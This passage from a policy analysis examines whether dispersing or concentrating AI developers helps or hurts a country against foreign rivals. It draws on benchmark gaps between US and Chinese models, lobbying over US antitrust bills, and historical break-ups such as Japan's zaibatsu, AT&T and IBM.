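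Chinese developers offer a rough test of the formula. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 after a training run of about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, with about 11 times as much training compute. The best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, so the two-point gap adds another month or two, which put Kimi K2.5 about seven months behind. For an elevenfold difference in compute, the formula predicts a longer lag, 18 months at fivefold annual growth or 11 months with efficiency gains included. But this is only one comparison, Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap.

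Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". It uses scores from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) notes that American private investment in AI was 23 times as large as China's.

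The 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, by the usual formula for chess ratings, which Arena scores resemble. That advantage is small, though the top four American companies were even closer, within 25 points of one another. The AI Index describes the difference as a 2.7% lead, but the percentage means little because Arena scores have no natural zero.

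Arena may also understate the difference. According to an analysis cited in the AI Index, companies can test variants privately and tune their models to the kinds of questions Arena's users ask. The ECI shows a wider gap. Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days apart in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.6 points higher, equivalent to nearly six months of progress.

Separate Chinese companies are short of chips, partly because of American export controls. If they can still stay within six to nine months of the frontier, a country with far more compute should be able to split it among several developers without falling hopelessly behind. But following is easier than leading, because Chinese developers can study American models and published research. If a secretive Chinese national project pulled ahead, American developers might have little to copy.

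### Why the loss could be smaller

Open-weight models let a small developer start from someone else's training run. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. With ten equal developers and fivefold growth, the formula predicts that each developer would be 17 months behind. None would need to be that far behind if every developer could start from a model four months behind the best closed models.

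The lag may be longer than four months. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. Epoch AI illustrates a gap of that size with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. It puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't tune their models to, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

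Open release helps a country's weaker developers keep up with its stronger ones, but it helps foreign rivals too, because they can download the same weights. American developers would also depend partly on Chinese developers' willingness to publish, since the top open-weight model on Arena in March 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5. If the Chinese government merged its developers, it could stop them publishing.

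Shared research has a similar effect, though companies now share less of it. The AI Index notes that the most capable models are among the least transparent. Ideas still spread when researchers change employers. In 2025 Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages to rebuild its AI laboratory. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 155 on the ECI, about a point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the month before. Meta also bought many chips, so it is hard to say how much the new staff contributed.

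Several developers could also pool their chips for one training run. A run no longer has to take place in a single cluster of connected chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explaining that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI controlled the software and the design of the whole run. Competing companies would have to agree on both and reveal some of their methods to one another. If they trained every frontier model together, the industry would in effect be concentrated again.

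Separate developers also try different approaches. Suppose four teams each try a different new training method, and each method has a 30% chance of working. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. A single project could also run four teams, but they would share a budget and a boss, who might favour one team and cut funding for the rest.

Competition can help an AI developer notice that a smaller model could do better. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI then changed course with GPT-5. A national project with no domestic competitor might have taken longer to notice the problem.

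### Why the loss could be larger

Independent developers repeat one another's work. This could waste a lot of chips, since most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Suppose a single project has enough compute to run 100 different experiments. If that compute is split equally among four developers, each can run 25. If ten of those are the same for all four, the country learns the results of only 70 different experiments, and each developer knows only its own 25 results unless the others publish.

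Some duplication is useful, because a second team may catch a mistake or succeed where the first gave up. It is most wasteful when everyone already knows which experiments to run and only needs the chips to run them. Having several teams is worth more when nobody knows which approach will work, because they may try different ones.

Automated AI research could make a country lose much more ground by splitting its compute. AI agents that write code and run experiments need chips, so a developer with four times the compute can run about four times as many agents. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Globaia reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and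 October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the pace had risen by as little as 1.3 times or as much as three times, and it guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. For now, AI mostly assists human researchers and cannot handle the most important parts of training alone.

If agents did most of the research, the lag might grow every year. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of the number of agents, because many of them try similar things. A developer with a quarter of a project's agents then works half as fast. If the project's efficiency triples each year, the developer's grows only 1.7-fold (the square root of 3). The developer's effective compute falls from a quarter of the project's to a twelfth after two years. If raw compute grows fivefold a year for both, the lag increases from about 8 months to 14.

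Sharing discoveries immediately would keep the gap from widening, since the four developers together have as many agents as the project. But the more valuable a discovery is, the less willing a company will be to share it. The square-root rule is invented, and nobody knows how research speed will depend on the number of agents. If more agents do mean faster research, whether a country is above or below the break-even point matters a great deal. With six times China's compute between them, four American developers could each run more agents than a merged Chinese project, provided they gave research the same share of their chips, and the compounding would then work in America's favour.

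## Do limits on large technology firms help foreign rivals?

Americans have argued for years about whether to break up Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Opponents often claim that weakening these companies would help China. They first made this "China argument" in antitrust disputes over search engines, app stores and social networks. Parts of it also apply to AI developers, some with more force.

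### Why a break-up might help China

The most serious part of the argument concerns the cost of research. In *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (January 2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reports that the five largest American technology companies spend over $150 billion a year on research and development, more than any country except the United States and China. A big company can spread the cost of a project over more sales, so it can afford risky research that a small one can't. ITIF accepts that many small firms might together spend as much, but doubts that they could pool the money for one enormous project.

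ITIF also thinks the US government has too much debt to match China's subsidies, so companies have to pay for the research themselves. ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* reports that the five companies spent more on research in 2021 than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined.

The American military also relies on a few very large suppliers. *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* (Bateman, 2019) gives the example of JEDI, a global cloud computing system the Pentagon was planning. Only Amazon and Microsoft qualified to bid, because few other companies could pay for a worldwide network of hardened data centres. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and later divided its replacement among four very large companies.

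Bateman thinks the size of American technology firms also helps with intelligence gathering. The US government can legally compel American companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents, and the most popular services have the most foreign users. If smaller American sites lost those users to Alibaba or Baidu, the data would go to companies that can ignore American law.

The argument also depends on China letting its own giants grow freely. In September 2021, 12 former national security officials, including the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, asked Congress to pause a group of antitrust bills. They warned that the United States could lose its technological lead if it broke up American companies and left Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba alone. Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) pointed out that the officials had not mentioned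 China's crackdown: Chinese regulators were seeking to break up the payments app Alipay, and Xi Jinping had blocked its owner's planned record share sale the year before.

China's national champions therefore did face limits. But the crackdown also showed the state's power over them, so it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about a merger of Chinese AI developers.

### Replies from the left and the right

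Critics on the left and right reject the China argument for much the same reasons. The American Economic Liberties Project (2021) and four other progressive groups answered the former officials within a month. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Ellis and Frederick (2022) made a similar case in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*. Ellis also had an interest in the outcome, because he was general counsel of Rumble, which was suing Google on antitrust grounds.

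Both groups of critics doubt that the largest companies are on America's side in its rivalry with China. Ellis and Frederick note that Apple assembles nearly all its iPhones in China and earns almost a fifth of its revenue there. In 2017 Apple agreed to store Chinese users' iCloud data and its encryption keys on servers there. At the end of 2020, 10% of Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft's AI research labs were in China. More recently, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, accused the company's executives in Senate testimony of secretly undermining American security to build an $18 billion business in China.

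These ties are good evidence that big companies put profit before national strategy, but weaker evidence that smaller companies would behave differently. An independent iPhone business, for example, would still have its factories in China. If there were more companies, however, some would probably choose other suppliers or stay out of the Chinese market, which would leave China with less leverage over the industry as a whole.

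Critics also argue that monopolies innovate less. Ellis and Frederick cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who explained in 1962 that a dominant company gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the product replaces sales the dominant company already has. Dominant companies can also buy promising rivals and shut them down.

Too much competition can slow innovation, since it cuts the profits that pay for research and makes it easier for rivals to copy a discovery. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes an "inverted U", in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Corrigan still favours more competition in AI, and suggests that a more varied American industry might have produced its own DeepSeek. This suggestion is speculative, since Corrigan also says that American controls forced DeepSeek to find a more efficient approach.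 No antitrust policy would have put American developers under the same pressure.

Dependence on a few companies can itself be a security risk. The American Economic Liberties Project warns that monopolies "pool risk" as well as resources, because they give spies and hackers a few very valuable targets. Corrigan cites the July 2024 failure in which a faulty product from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies.

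A break-up reduces this dependence only if it creates competing suppliers of the same thing. Separating YouTube from Google Search would create two companies but no new search engine. Splitting a cloud business into two competing companies would give the Pentagon another supplier, but each company would be smaller, which is what Bateman worries about.

Bateman doesn't think big companies should be exempt from antitrust law, and he blames them for spreading terrorist content and helping Beijing. He proposes that courts design break-ups to protect national security and that Congress hear from security experts first.

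### How a break-up could change the Pentagon's access to AI

In *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence*, Foster and Arnold (2020) divide the security question into three parts: whether companies would invent as much, whether the Pentagon could buy what they invented, and whether rivals could steal it. They wrote the paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, to set out questions for further research.

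**Innovation.** Smaller companies would have less data, money and compute. Having less data might hurt them only modestly, since large companies often can't use all the data they hold. An image-recognition experiment at Google also found that performance rose only logarithmically with the amount of data, so each doubling brought the same improvement.

Money matters more, but the companies created by breaking up a giant would still have plenty of it. A company with a quarter of Alphabet's research budget would be larger than 77 of the 100 companies that devote the biggest share of their spending to research. Some studies find that small firms produce more patents per dollar, while others find that large firms do research more productively. Few of these studies compare giants with companies that are merely large.

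Better evidence would come from comparing how much AI developers of different sizes achieve with each unit of compute, and from finding out whether the parts of a divided company could rent or pool the chips they lost. Foster and Arnold suggest shared compute might more than make up for the loss.

The largest technology companies have little reason to build what the military wants. In 2016, defence contracts brought in less than 1% of sales at Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and none at Google or Facebook. Palantir, a much smaller company, earned half its revenue from government contracts. Smaller firms are also less likely to have foreign business that makes the Pentagon distrust them. But defence contracting is slow and expensive, and five audits found that the Pentagon did not give priority to small businesses.

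Contract records could help settle this by showing whether smaller AI companies win major contracts and deliver working systems as quickly as large ones. Ellis and Frederick cite an encouraging case, the start-up Anduril, which won a contract worth almost $1 billion in 2022. But Anduril makes drones and military software, so its success doesn't show that a small company could supply a frontier model.

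A small company usually has less to spend on keeping out foreign hackers. But a giant has more staff and systems to attack, and if it were broken up, its parts might still be big enough to defend themselves well. Foster and Arnold consider this the most provisional part of their analysis. Records of past thefts would help test it, as would trials in which hired attackers try to steal models from companies of different sizes.

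For frontier AI, the number of companies matters as well as their size. As with safety lapses, more developers mean more chances of a security failure, and a foreign government needs to steal only one good model. Dispersal would probably make theft easier unless every developer met a strict security standard.

### The campaign against the 2022 platform bills

In 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved two bills with support from both parties. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. The Open App Markets Act would have opened Apple's and Google's mobile app stores to competition. Neither bill would have split a company, so the argument that research needs scale hardly applied to them.

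Opponents still cited national security against the bills, but for a different reason. In April 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, seven former officials warned in an open letter that giving every business equal access to American platforms would let foreign adversaries into the platforms' software and hardware. Panetta and two others had also signed the 2021 letter. The industry group TechNet promoted the new letter in *Former Cabinet Secretaries, CIA Directors, Military Leaders, and Other National Security Officials*. Ellis and Frederick replied that the first bill excluded companies under the Chinese government's control, and that both bills allowed security measures as long as these applied equally to everyone. Courts and regulators would still have had to interpret those exceptions.

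Many of the people who made the security argument had financial ties to the industry:

- All 12 signers of the 2021 letter had ties to big technology companies, according to a Politico investigation that Ellis and Frederick cite. One of them, the former intelligence director Dan Coats, also helped write a paper against the House bills, as Competition Policy International's *New study says antitrust bills put US security at risk* reported. The paper came from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.
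- Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, wrote to congressional leaders with two other former officials in 2022. They did not disclose that CCIA had paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500, a sum that Fang (2024), in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, found in tax records.
- Facebook founded American Edge, a group that bought advertisements and placed newspaper articles warning that the bills would help China and Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook secretly funded campaign to kill anti-Big Tech legislation*.

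Jeh Johnson, a former homeland security secretary, was more open. A note to the April 2022 letter disclosed that his law firm had technology clients with an interest in the bills.

These payments make the letters weak evidence of what security agencies themselves feared, though the letters' arguments may still be correct. The Biden administration, which had access to current intelligence, supported the American Innovation and Choice Online Act.

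Neither bill became law. Mike Davis, founder of the conservative Article III Project, wrote in The Washington Times (2025) that many conservatives in Congress had "fell for" the security argument. The argument may well have changed some votes, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the rest of the lobbying. Fang describes a campaign costing hundreds of millions of dollars that stressed security and jobs to Republicans and used other messages for Democrats. A government could similarly abandon a plan to disperse its AI industry because the affected companies had exaggerated a foreign threat.

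### The argument since 2025

Google revived the argument after a judge ruled that it had an illegal monopoly in online search. Sisco and Alba reported in *Google urges Trump DoJ to reverse course on breaking up company* that Google's representatives cited national security in March 2025 when they asked the Trump administration's Justice Department to back away from a break-up. The next month, Google claimed in *DOJ’s sweeping remedies would harm America’s economy and technological leadership* that splitting off the Chrome browser and the Android phone system would weaken their security. Davis complained that Google had given the Justice Department no specifics about how its monopoly protected the country.

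The Justice Department also wanted the court's remedies to cover generative AI, because it expected Google to use AI to get around them. Google's lawyer answered that competing AI companies were doing "just fine", according to Fortune. In September 2025 the judge declined to order the sale of Chrome but required Google to share some search data with competitors. The proposed break-up was meant to open up the search market and would have left Google's AI laboratory intact.

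American Edge had already turned to AI in 2024, when it ran more than 150 Facebook advertisements warning that regulation would let China overtake the United States. It spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on them in about five months, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. The advertisements opposed AI regulation in general rather than limits on the size of developers.

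ITIF's January 2025 article comes closer to opposing dispersal itself. It cites the computing cost of training GPT-4, well over $100 million, and a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in data centres and energy, as reasons not to weaken large companies. Congress has not come close to limiting the size of AI developers, so opponents have had no bill like those of 2022 to defeat. The Institute for Security and Technology's project *AI Antitrust and National Security* prepares for the possibility of such limits by studying how breaking up an AI laboratory, or making it share data, could affect security. It takes no position on how concentrated the industry should be.

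### What applies to frontier AI developers

The claim that research needs scale is stronger for frontier AI than for consumer platforms. If Google sold Chrome, its AI laboratory would keep its researchers and chips, though it might have less money for new ones. A per-developer cap, or splitting the laboratory itself, would immediately reduce the size of the largest model Google could train.

ITIF puts the five companies' average research spending at $30 billion a year each. If a company with that budget were split into four equal parts, each would have about $7.5 billion, less than the roughly $9 billion OpenAI expected to spend on research and development compute alone in 2025. Each part would therefore struggle to keep up with OpenAI, even if it spent its whole research budget on compute.

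But OpenAI is not one of the five giants. It reached the frontier by raising money from investors and renting chips, so a developer doesn't need a search engine or a phone business to pay for its research. Corrigan recalls that OpenAI started the generative AI boom on a relatively small budget, ahead of much richer companies.

OpenAI then needed one of those companies to keep operating. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits. In return, according to Corrigan, OpenAI made Microsoft its only cloud provider and promised it 75% of profits until the investment was repaid, and 49% after that. A country could have many legally independent developers that all depended on the same few cloud companies. Corrigan therefore wants more competition among the companies that supply compute. Foster and Arnold suggest requiring the largest cloud companies to sell compute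 at cost to firms below a certain size, which would be milder than a break-up.

Bateman's point about network effects matters less for AI. A social network is more useful when more people are on it, so a small one struggles even if it is well designed. But an AI model can write good code even for its first customer. A small American developer would lose customers to a Chinese one mainly if its own model were worse or more expensive, and quality and price both depend heavily on compute.

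The critics' point about ties to China is also weaker for some frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they have less to lose there than Apple does. Google and Microsoft have broader interests, and Corrigan notes that some prominent AI companies have opposed American policies meant to hold back China's AI industry.

The danger of relying on a few suppliers applies fully to AI, and it is greatest with a single national champion. With five frontier developers, the Pentagon can turn to another if one raises its prices, refuses a contract or releases a faulty model. A merger of all five would remove that choice. Going from five developers to fifty would add much less protection, because a buyer gains most from the first few alternatives.

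## Has foreign competition reversed a break-up before?

Opponents of breaking up American technology companies predict that China would benefit. Past break-ups offer a more rigorous test, because some governments began to disperse an industry while a foreign rival looked threatening. Some of them later changed course. None of these cases involves frontier AI. The questions for each are what the government dispersed, what pressure came from abroad, whether policy reversed, and, if it did, whether the pressure was the cause.

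The worry that breaking up companies weakens a country against foreign competitors dates back to at least 1912, according to Laskai and Foster (2024), whose history of antitrust and national security covers most of the American cases. That year Theodore Roosevelt, the former president best remembered for attacking monopolies, warned that a country that insisted on subdividing its industries would lose in world markets.

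| Case | Dispersal attempted | Foreign pressure | Reversal? | Did the pressure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan from 1945 | Holding companies dissolved, 325 firms marked for break-up | Communism in Asia, the Soviet Union | Mostly: 11 firms broken up | In large part, along with the cost of relief |
| AT&T, 1949–56 | Sale of its equipment maker | Korean War, Cold War | Yes | Largely, through the Defense Department |
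| AT&T, 1974–84 | Separation of local telephone companies | Soviet threat, foreign competition | No | Does not arise |
| IBM, 1969–82 | Break-up sought in court | European and Japanese computer makers | Lawsuit dropped | Probably not |
| Chinese platforms from 2020 | Fines, conduct rules and blocked deals | Rivalry with the United States | Partly | Slowdown at first, rivalry more later |

### Japan after 1945

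The largest deliberate break-up of industry took place in Japan under American occupation. Before the war, a few families controlled much of the economy through conglomerates called zaibatsu, each with a holding company at the top. In *Speech by Kenneth C. Royall, Secretary of the Army* (1948), Royall said that a dozen families had controlled over 75% of the country's commerce, industry and finance. American planners believed that the zaibatsu had encouraged the war, and wanted to break them up to make Japan more democratic and less able to rearm.

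The occupation authorities started by having the Japanese government take over the assets of 83 holding companies, and of the 56 people who headed the ten main families, and sell them to the public. They also ordered the two largest trading companies to dissolve. Mitsui & Co. became more than 220 companies and Mitsubishi Corporation more than 130, according to Takeda's *Contemporary Economic History of Japan* (2004). Individuals owned 53% of Japanese shares in 1945 and 69% in 1949.

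The next step was to split the large operating companies, such as steelmakers and shipbuilders. Japan's parliament passed a law for this in December 1947, and the authorities designated 325 companies under it. Then American policy changed. A review board arrived from the United States in mid-1948 and blocked many of the planned reorganisations. Sebald (1949) reported in *The Acting Political Adviser in Japan (Sebald) to the Secretary of State* that 297 of the 325 had been released by August 1949. In the end the authorities broke up 11 companies, or about 3% of those designated. They made three others dispose of factories and four dispose of shares.

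The authorities never designated the banks. At least five large banks had been candidates, but in July 1948 the authorities announced that splitting them was no longer necessary. Sebald complained that the banks could still buy shares in former zaibatsu companies. The share of Japanese stock held by financial institutions then rose from 10% in 1949 to 23% in 1953.

The results varied a lot between industries. Takeda compares the combined market share of the top three producers in 1937 and 1950. That share fell from 83% to 57% in Western-style paper and from 68% to 39% in steel ships, but it hardly changed in coal and rose from 92% to 100% in aluminium. The authorities split the largest brewer in two, and three companies still made all the beer. War damage also affected these figures, so the break-ups don't explain all the change.

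Americans at the time gave several reasons for the reversal, which historians call the "reverse course". George Kennan, the head of the State Department's planning staff, visited Tokyo in March 1948 and reported that occupation policies had made Japan "vulnerable to Communist pressures", according to The Diplomat (2015). That October the National Security Council adopted recommendations based on his report. According to the National Diet Library's summary, they combined military measures, such as long-term control of Okinawa and a bigger naval base at Yokosuka, with the return of former politicians and businessmen to public life.

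Cost was another motive. Royall complained that the United States was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on relief for occupied countries, and warned that "extreme deconcentration" could delay the day when Japan supported itself. The financial motive is hard to separate from the strategic one, because Royall also expected a hungry Japan to fall prey to totalitarian movements and wanted it strong enough to deter them elsewhere in the Far East.

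Schonberger, a historian of the occupation, dates the shift to the autumn of 1947 and notes that scholars disagree about its main cause. Miwa and Ramseyer (2005), in *The Good Occupation*, put more weight on domestic politics. They describe growing opposition in Washington to programmes they consider vindictive, and point out that Japanese voters overwhelmingly rejected the parties that favoured economic control in early 1949.

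The programme was about to release nine-tenths of its targets, which makes the official explanation hard to believe. McCoy (1948), in *Excessive Concentration of Economic Power in Japan*, told the Allied commission on Japan that the alterations were "relatively minor" and that events had overtaken the original plan. Relief costs alone might have led the Americans to spare some factories, but they probably would not have reversed the programme this far without the Cold War.

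The United States broke up Japanese companies partly to keep Japan weak, and it lost one of its main reasons for the policy once it wanted a strong ally. By contrast, a government that disperses its own AI industry is not trying to weaken its country, so to reverse course it would have to give up something it still values at home.

After the occupation ended in 1952, some of the Japanese companies that had been broken up merged again. These mergers are closer to the argument about AI, because Japan was sovereign by then and foreign competition was a stated motive. The three companies that the authorities had split from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries recombined in 1964, and the two main successors of Nippon Steel merged in 1970. Time magazine reported that Japan's moves to open its market had persuaded many companies to compete less at home so that they could compete better with foreigners, and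 that the government encouraged them.

But the reversals took 14 and 20 years and were incomplete. The three successors of Oji Paper announced a merger in 1968 but never carried it out. The old families did not regain control of the conglomerates either, so the part of the programme that the Americans had finished before 1948 largely survived.

### AT&T, with one outcome in 1956 and the opposite in 1984

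The American telephone company AT&T is the best case for comparison, because the Defense Department opposed its break-up twice and won only once.

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Korean War began the next year. AT&T's executives lobbied hard, reminding the government what its research centre, Bell Labs, had contributed in the Second World War, and the defence secretary persuaded President Truman to delay the case. In 1956 the Eisenhower administration settled it with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric and its telephone monopoly, which lasted another 28 years. Laskai and Foster attribute this outcome to fierce lobbying by the Defense Department, which worked with AT&T on many projects.

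In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to other companies and stay out of unregulated businesses such as computing. The licensing spread the technology even though the company remained whole.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the Reagan administration inherited the case. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told the Senate that the Pentagon relied on AT&T's national network to command its forces, including in a nuclear war. The commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, worried about American competitiveness. Both asked Reagan to stop William Baxter, the official in charge of the case. Reagan sympathised with them but refused to intervene, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984.

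This counts against the thesis that foreign rivalry undoes dispersal. The break-up went ahead during one of the tenser periods of the Cold War, despite objections from two cabinet members. But chance played some part. The attorney general had recused himself and so could not restrain Baxter, and another president might have given Weinberger what he asked for. *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, which draws on about a century of American cases, finds that presidents play an important role in settling such conflicts. It also finds that economic considerations have gained weight over time when they conflict with security.

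The Pentagon needed the networks to work together, and this also turned out to be possible without a monopoly. Judge Harold Greene heard the Defense Department's concerns and found "substantial merit" in some of them. The final plan created a central control centre, so that in an emergency the government could operate the separately owned networks through a single point of contact.

The industry did concentrate again later. The break-up created seven regional companies, and by 2006 mergers had reduced them to three, one of which had bought the old AT&T and taken its name. The companies merged for ordinary business reasons, and permissive regulators let them. Foreign rivalry had little to do with it, so an industry can become concentrated again without any threat from abroad.

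Some American policy experts later blamed the break-up for the lack of an American competitor to Huawei, a view that Laskai and Foster consider credulous. William Barr, attorney general in the first Trump administration, wanted the government to fund a national champion in 5G, the mobile technology in which Huawei led, but the idea won little support. The administration had more effect when it defended an existing company, the chipmaker Qualcomm. In 2019 its Justice Department sided with Qualcomm in an antitrust case brought by another American agency, arguing that a penalty would give China the lead in 5G standards. Qualcomm won its appeal, but on other grounds.

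### IBM

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising the computer industry, and sought to break up the company. The trial began in 1975 and was still going on when Baxter dropped the case on 8 January 1982, the day he announced the AT&T settlement.

IBM had argued that breaking it up would be a windfall for European and Japanese manufacturers. This was more plausible in 1982 than in 1969, because Japanese companies were catching up in large computers. But Baxter said he dropped the case because it had no merit. On the same day, he went ahead with breaking up AT&T over the objections of the defence and commerce secretaries, so fear of foreign rivals probably did not decide the IBM case. IBM's position had also weakened at home, as smaller computers from other American companies took a growing share of the market.

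The government dropped its lawsuit against IBM in 1982 without breaking up the company, so there was no break-up to reverse. The suit may still have dispersed the industry a little. In 1969 IBM began selling software separately from its machines, which helped independent software companies grow, and it kept doing so after the suit ended.

A case that lasts 13 years is poorly suited to a fast-moving industry. The market the government complained about in 1969 had largely disappeared before any judge could rule on it. In frontier AI, a company might lose its lead or extend it enormously while lawyers were still taking evidence.

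### How the United States answered Japan in the 1980s

Japan's success in the 1980s came close to the situation that worries AI policymakers, since Japanese companies coordinated with one another with their government's help. Congress and the Reagan administration saw antitrust law as a handicap. In 1982 Congress unanimously passed two laws that loosened the rules for exporters, hoping that American companies would form large trading groups like Japan's, but few did. A 1918 antitrust exemption for exporters, passed in response to European cartels, had also had little effect. Companies evidently do not combine when they see no profit in it, even if the law allows it.

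The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 mattered more. Companies that did research together had risked paying triple damages if a court found they had broken antitrust law. The act required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and limited damages to actual losses for ventures that registered with the government. The companies could still compete in everything else.

Sematech, which 14 American chipmakers founded in 1987, was the best-known result. The Defense Department paid about half its costs, roughly $100 million a year. Members worked together on manufacturing methods and equipment but competed in designing and selling chips. Laskai and Foster credit Sematech with helping to revive the American chip industry and say it would have broken antitrust law without the 1984 act. They call the act's overall effect debatable, however.

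Sematech shows that a government can respond to a rival's coordinated industry without merging its own companies. The consortium worked on problems that all its members shared and few customers would notice. AI developers could probably cooperate similarly on data centre design or defences against hackers. A shared training run would be harder, because the model is the product they compete to sell.

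According to *History and Turning the Antitrust Page* (2021), concern about foreign competition did much to weaken American antitrust enforcement generally in the late twentieth century. This effect is easy to miss in a list of famous cases, because lawsuits the government never files leave little record. A country worried about a rival might similarly keep its existing AI developers separate but stop objecting to new mergers.

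### China's platform companies

China's crackdown began in November 2020, when regulators halted the share sale of Ant, the Alibaba affiliate that owns Alipay, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for making merchants sell only on its site. They then fined the delivery company Meituan, blocked a merger of two video-game streaming companies backed by Tencent, and made Ant restructure under closer financial supervision.

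This campaign targeted the power of large companies but dispersed ownership very little. Regulators opened parts of the market without ordering Alibaba or Tencent to split.

The government began to soften its tone in March 2022, after a collapse in Chinese technology shares. Vice-Premier Liu He promised that regulation would become more predictable, and in April the Communist Party's leadership called for support for the "healthy development" of platform companies. By then Shanghai was in lockdown. The economy grew by 3% that year against a target of about 5.5%, and urban youth unemployment reached almost 20%. At their annual economic meeting in December, leaders called on the platforms to support growth, create jobs and compete internationally.

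The timing suggests that the slowdown was the main reason at first. The government changed its tone about seven months before the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and before ChatGPT made AI a national priority in either country. Rivalry already had some influence, because part of the fall in share prices came from an American threat to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges.

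Rivalry explains more of what followed. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success, Xi Jinping publicly met the heads of private technology companies, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. A week later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. China's economy was still weak, so the government also had domestic reasons to court these companies, but it now treated them as important to technological self-reliance.

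Alibaba is also a small example of foreign pressure stopping a break-up. In March 2023 it announced that it would divide itself into six business groups, most of which could sell shares separately. In November it cancelled the separation of its cloud business, citing uncertainty created by American chip controls. The plan was Alibaba's own, at least formally, and managers may have had other reasons to drop it. Still, a company that can't easily replace its chips has good reason to keep its cloud business and its AI researchers together.

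The reversal left much of the regulators' work in place, and the state kept the means to apply pressure again. China's stricter antitrust law took effect in August 2022, after the state had begun to ease off, and regulators fined Ant another 7 billion yuan in 2023.

### When do governments reverse?

A break-up is easiest to abandon before it is finished. The Americans in Japan could cancel hundreds of break-ups by releasing companies from a list, and the Eisenhower administration only had to settle a lawsuit. Undoing a completed break-up took much longer. The successors of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had separate managers, shareholders and factories for 14 years before they merged again.

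Frontier AI looks more like the unfinished cases, even after dispersal. A per-developer cap works only while the government enforces it, and a minister could suspend it quickly. Developers could then pool their compute through rental contracts, without merging or moving any chips. A full separation of laboratories, staff and data centres would take longer to undo, but still much less time than rejoining steelworks.

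The outcome also depends on whether the government can get what it needs without a merger. The Pentagon could use a divided telephone network once it had a control centre, and American chipmakers could share research without merging. AI developers could meet many military needs in similar ways, for example by agreeing common standards for secure systems. But if a government believes it needs the largest possible training run to keep up with a rival, several smaller runs won't satisfy it, and it will have a much stronger reason to merge developers than it had with AT&T.

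The kind of rival also matters. The Soviet Union was a military enemy, and fear of communism helped save AT&T in 1956 and most of the 325 Japanese companies from being broken up. Japan in the 1980s was a commercial rival but also an ally, and the United States broke up AT&T even while worrying about Japanese competition. China is both a military rival of the United States and a close competitor in AI, a combination missing from the earlier cases. The mild American response to Japan may therefore mislead us about how Washington would react to a Chinese national project.

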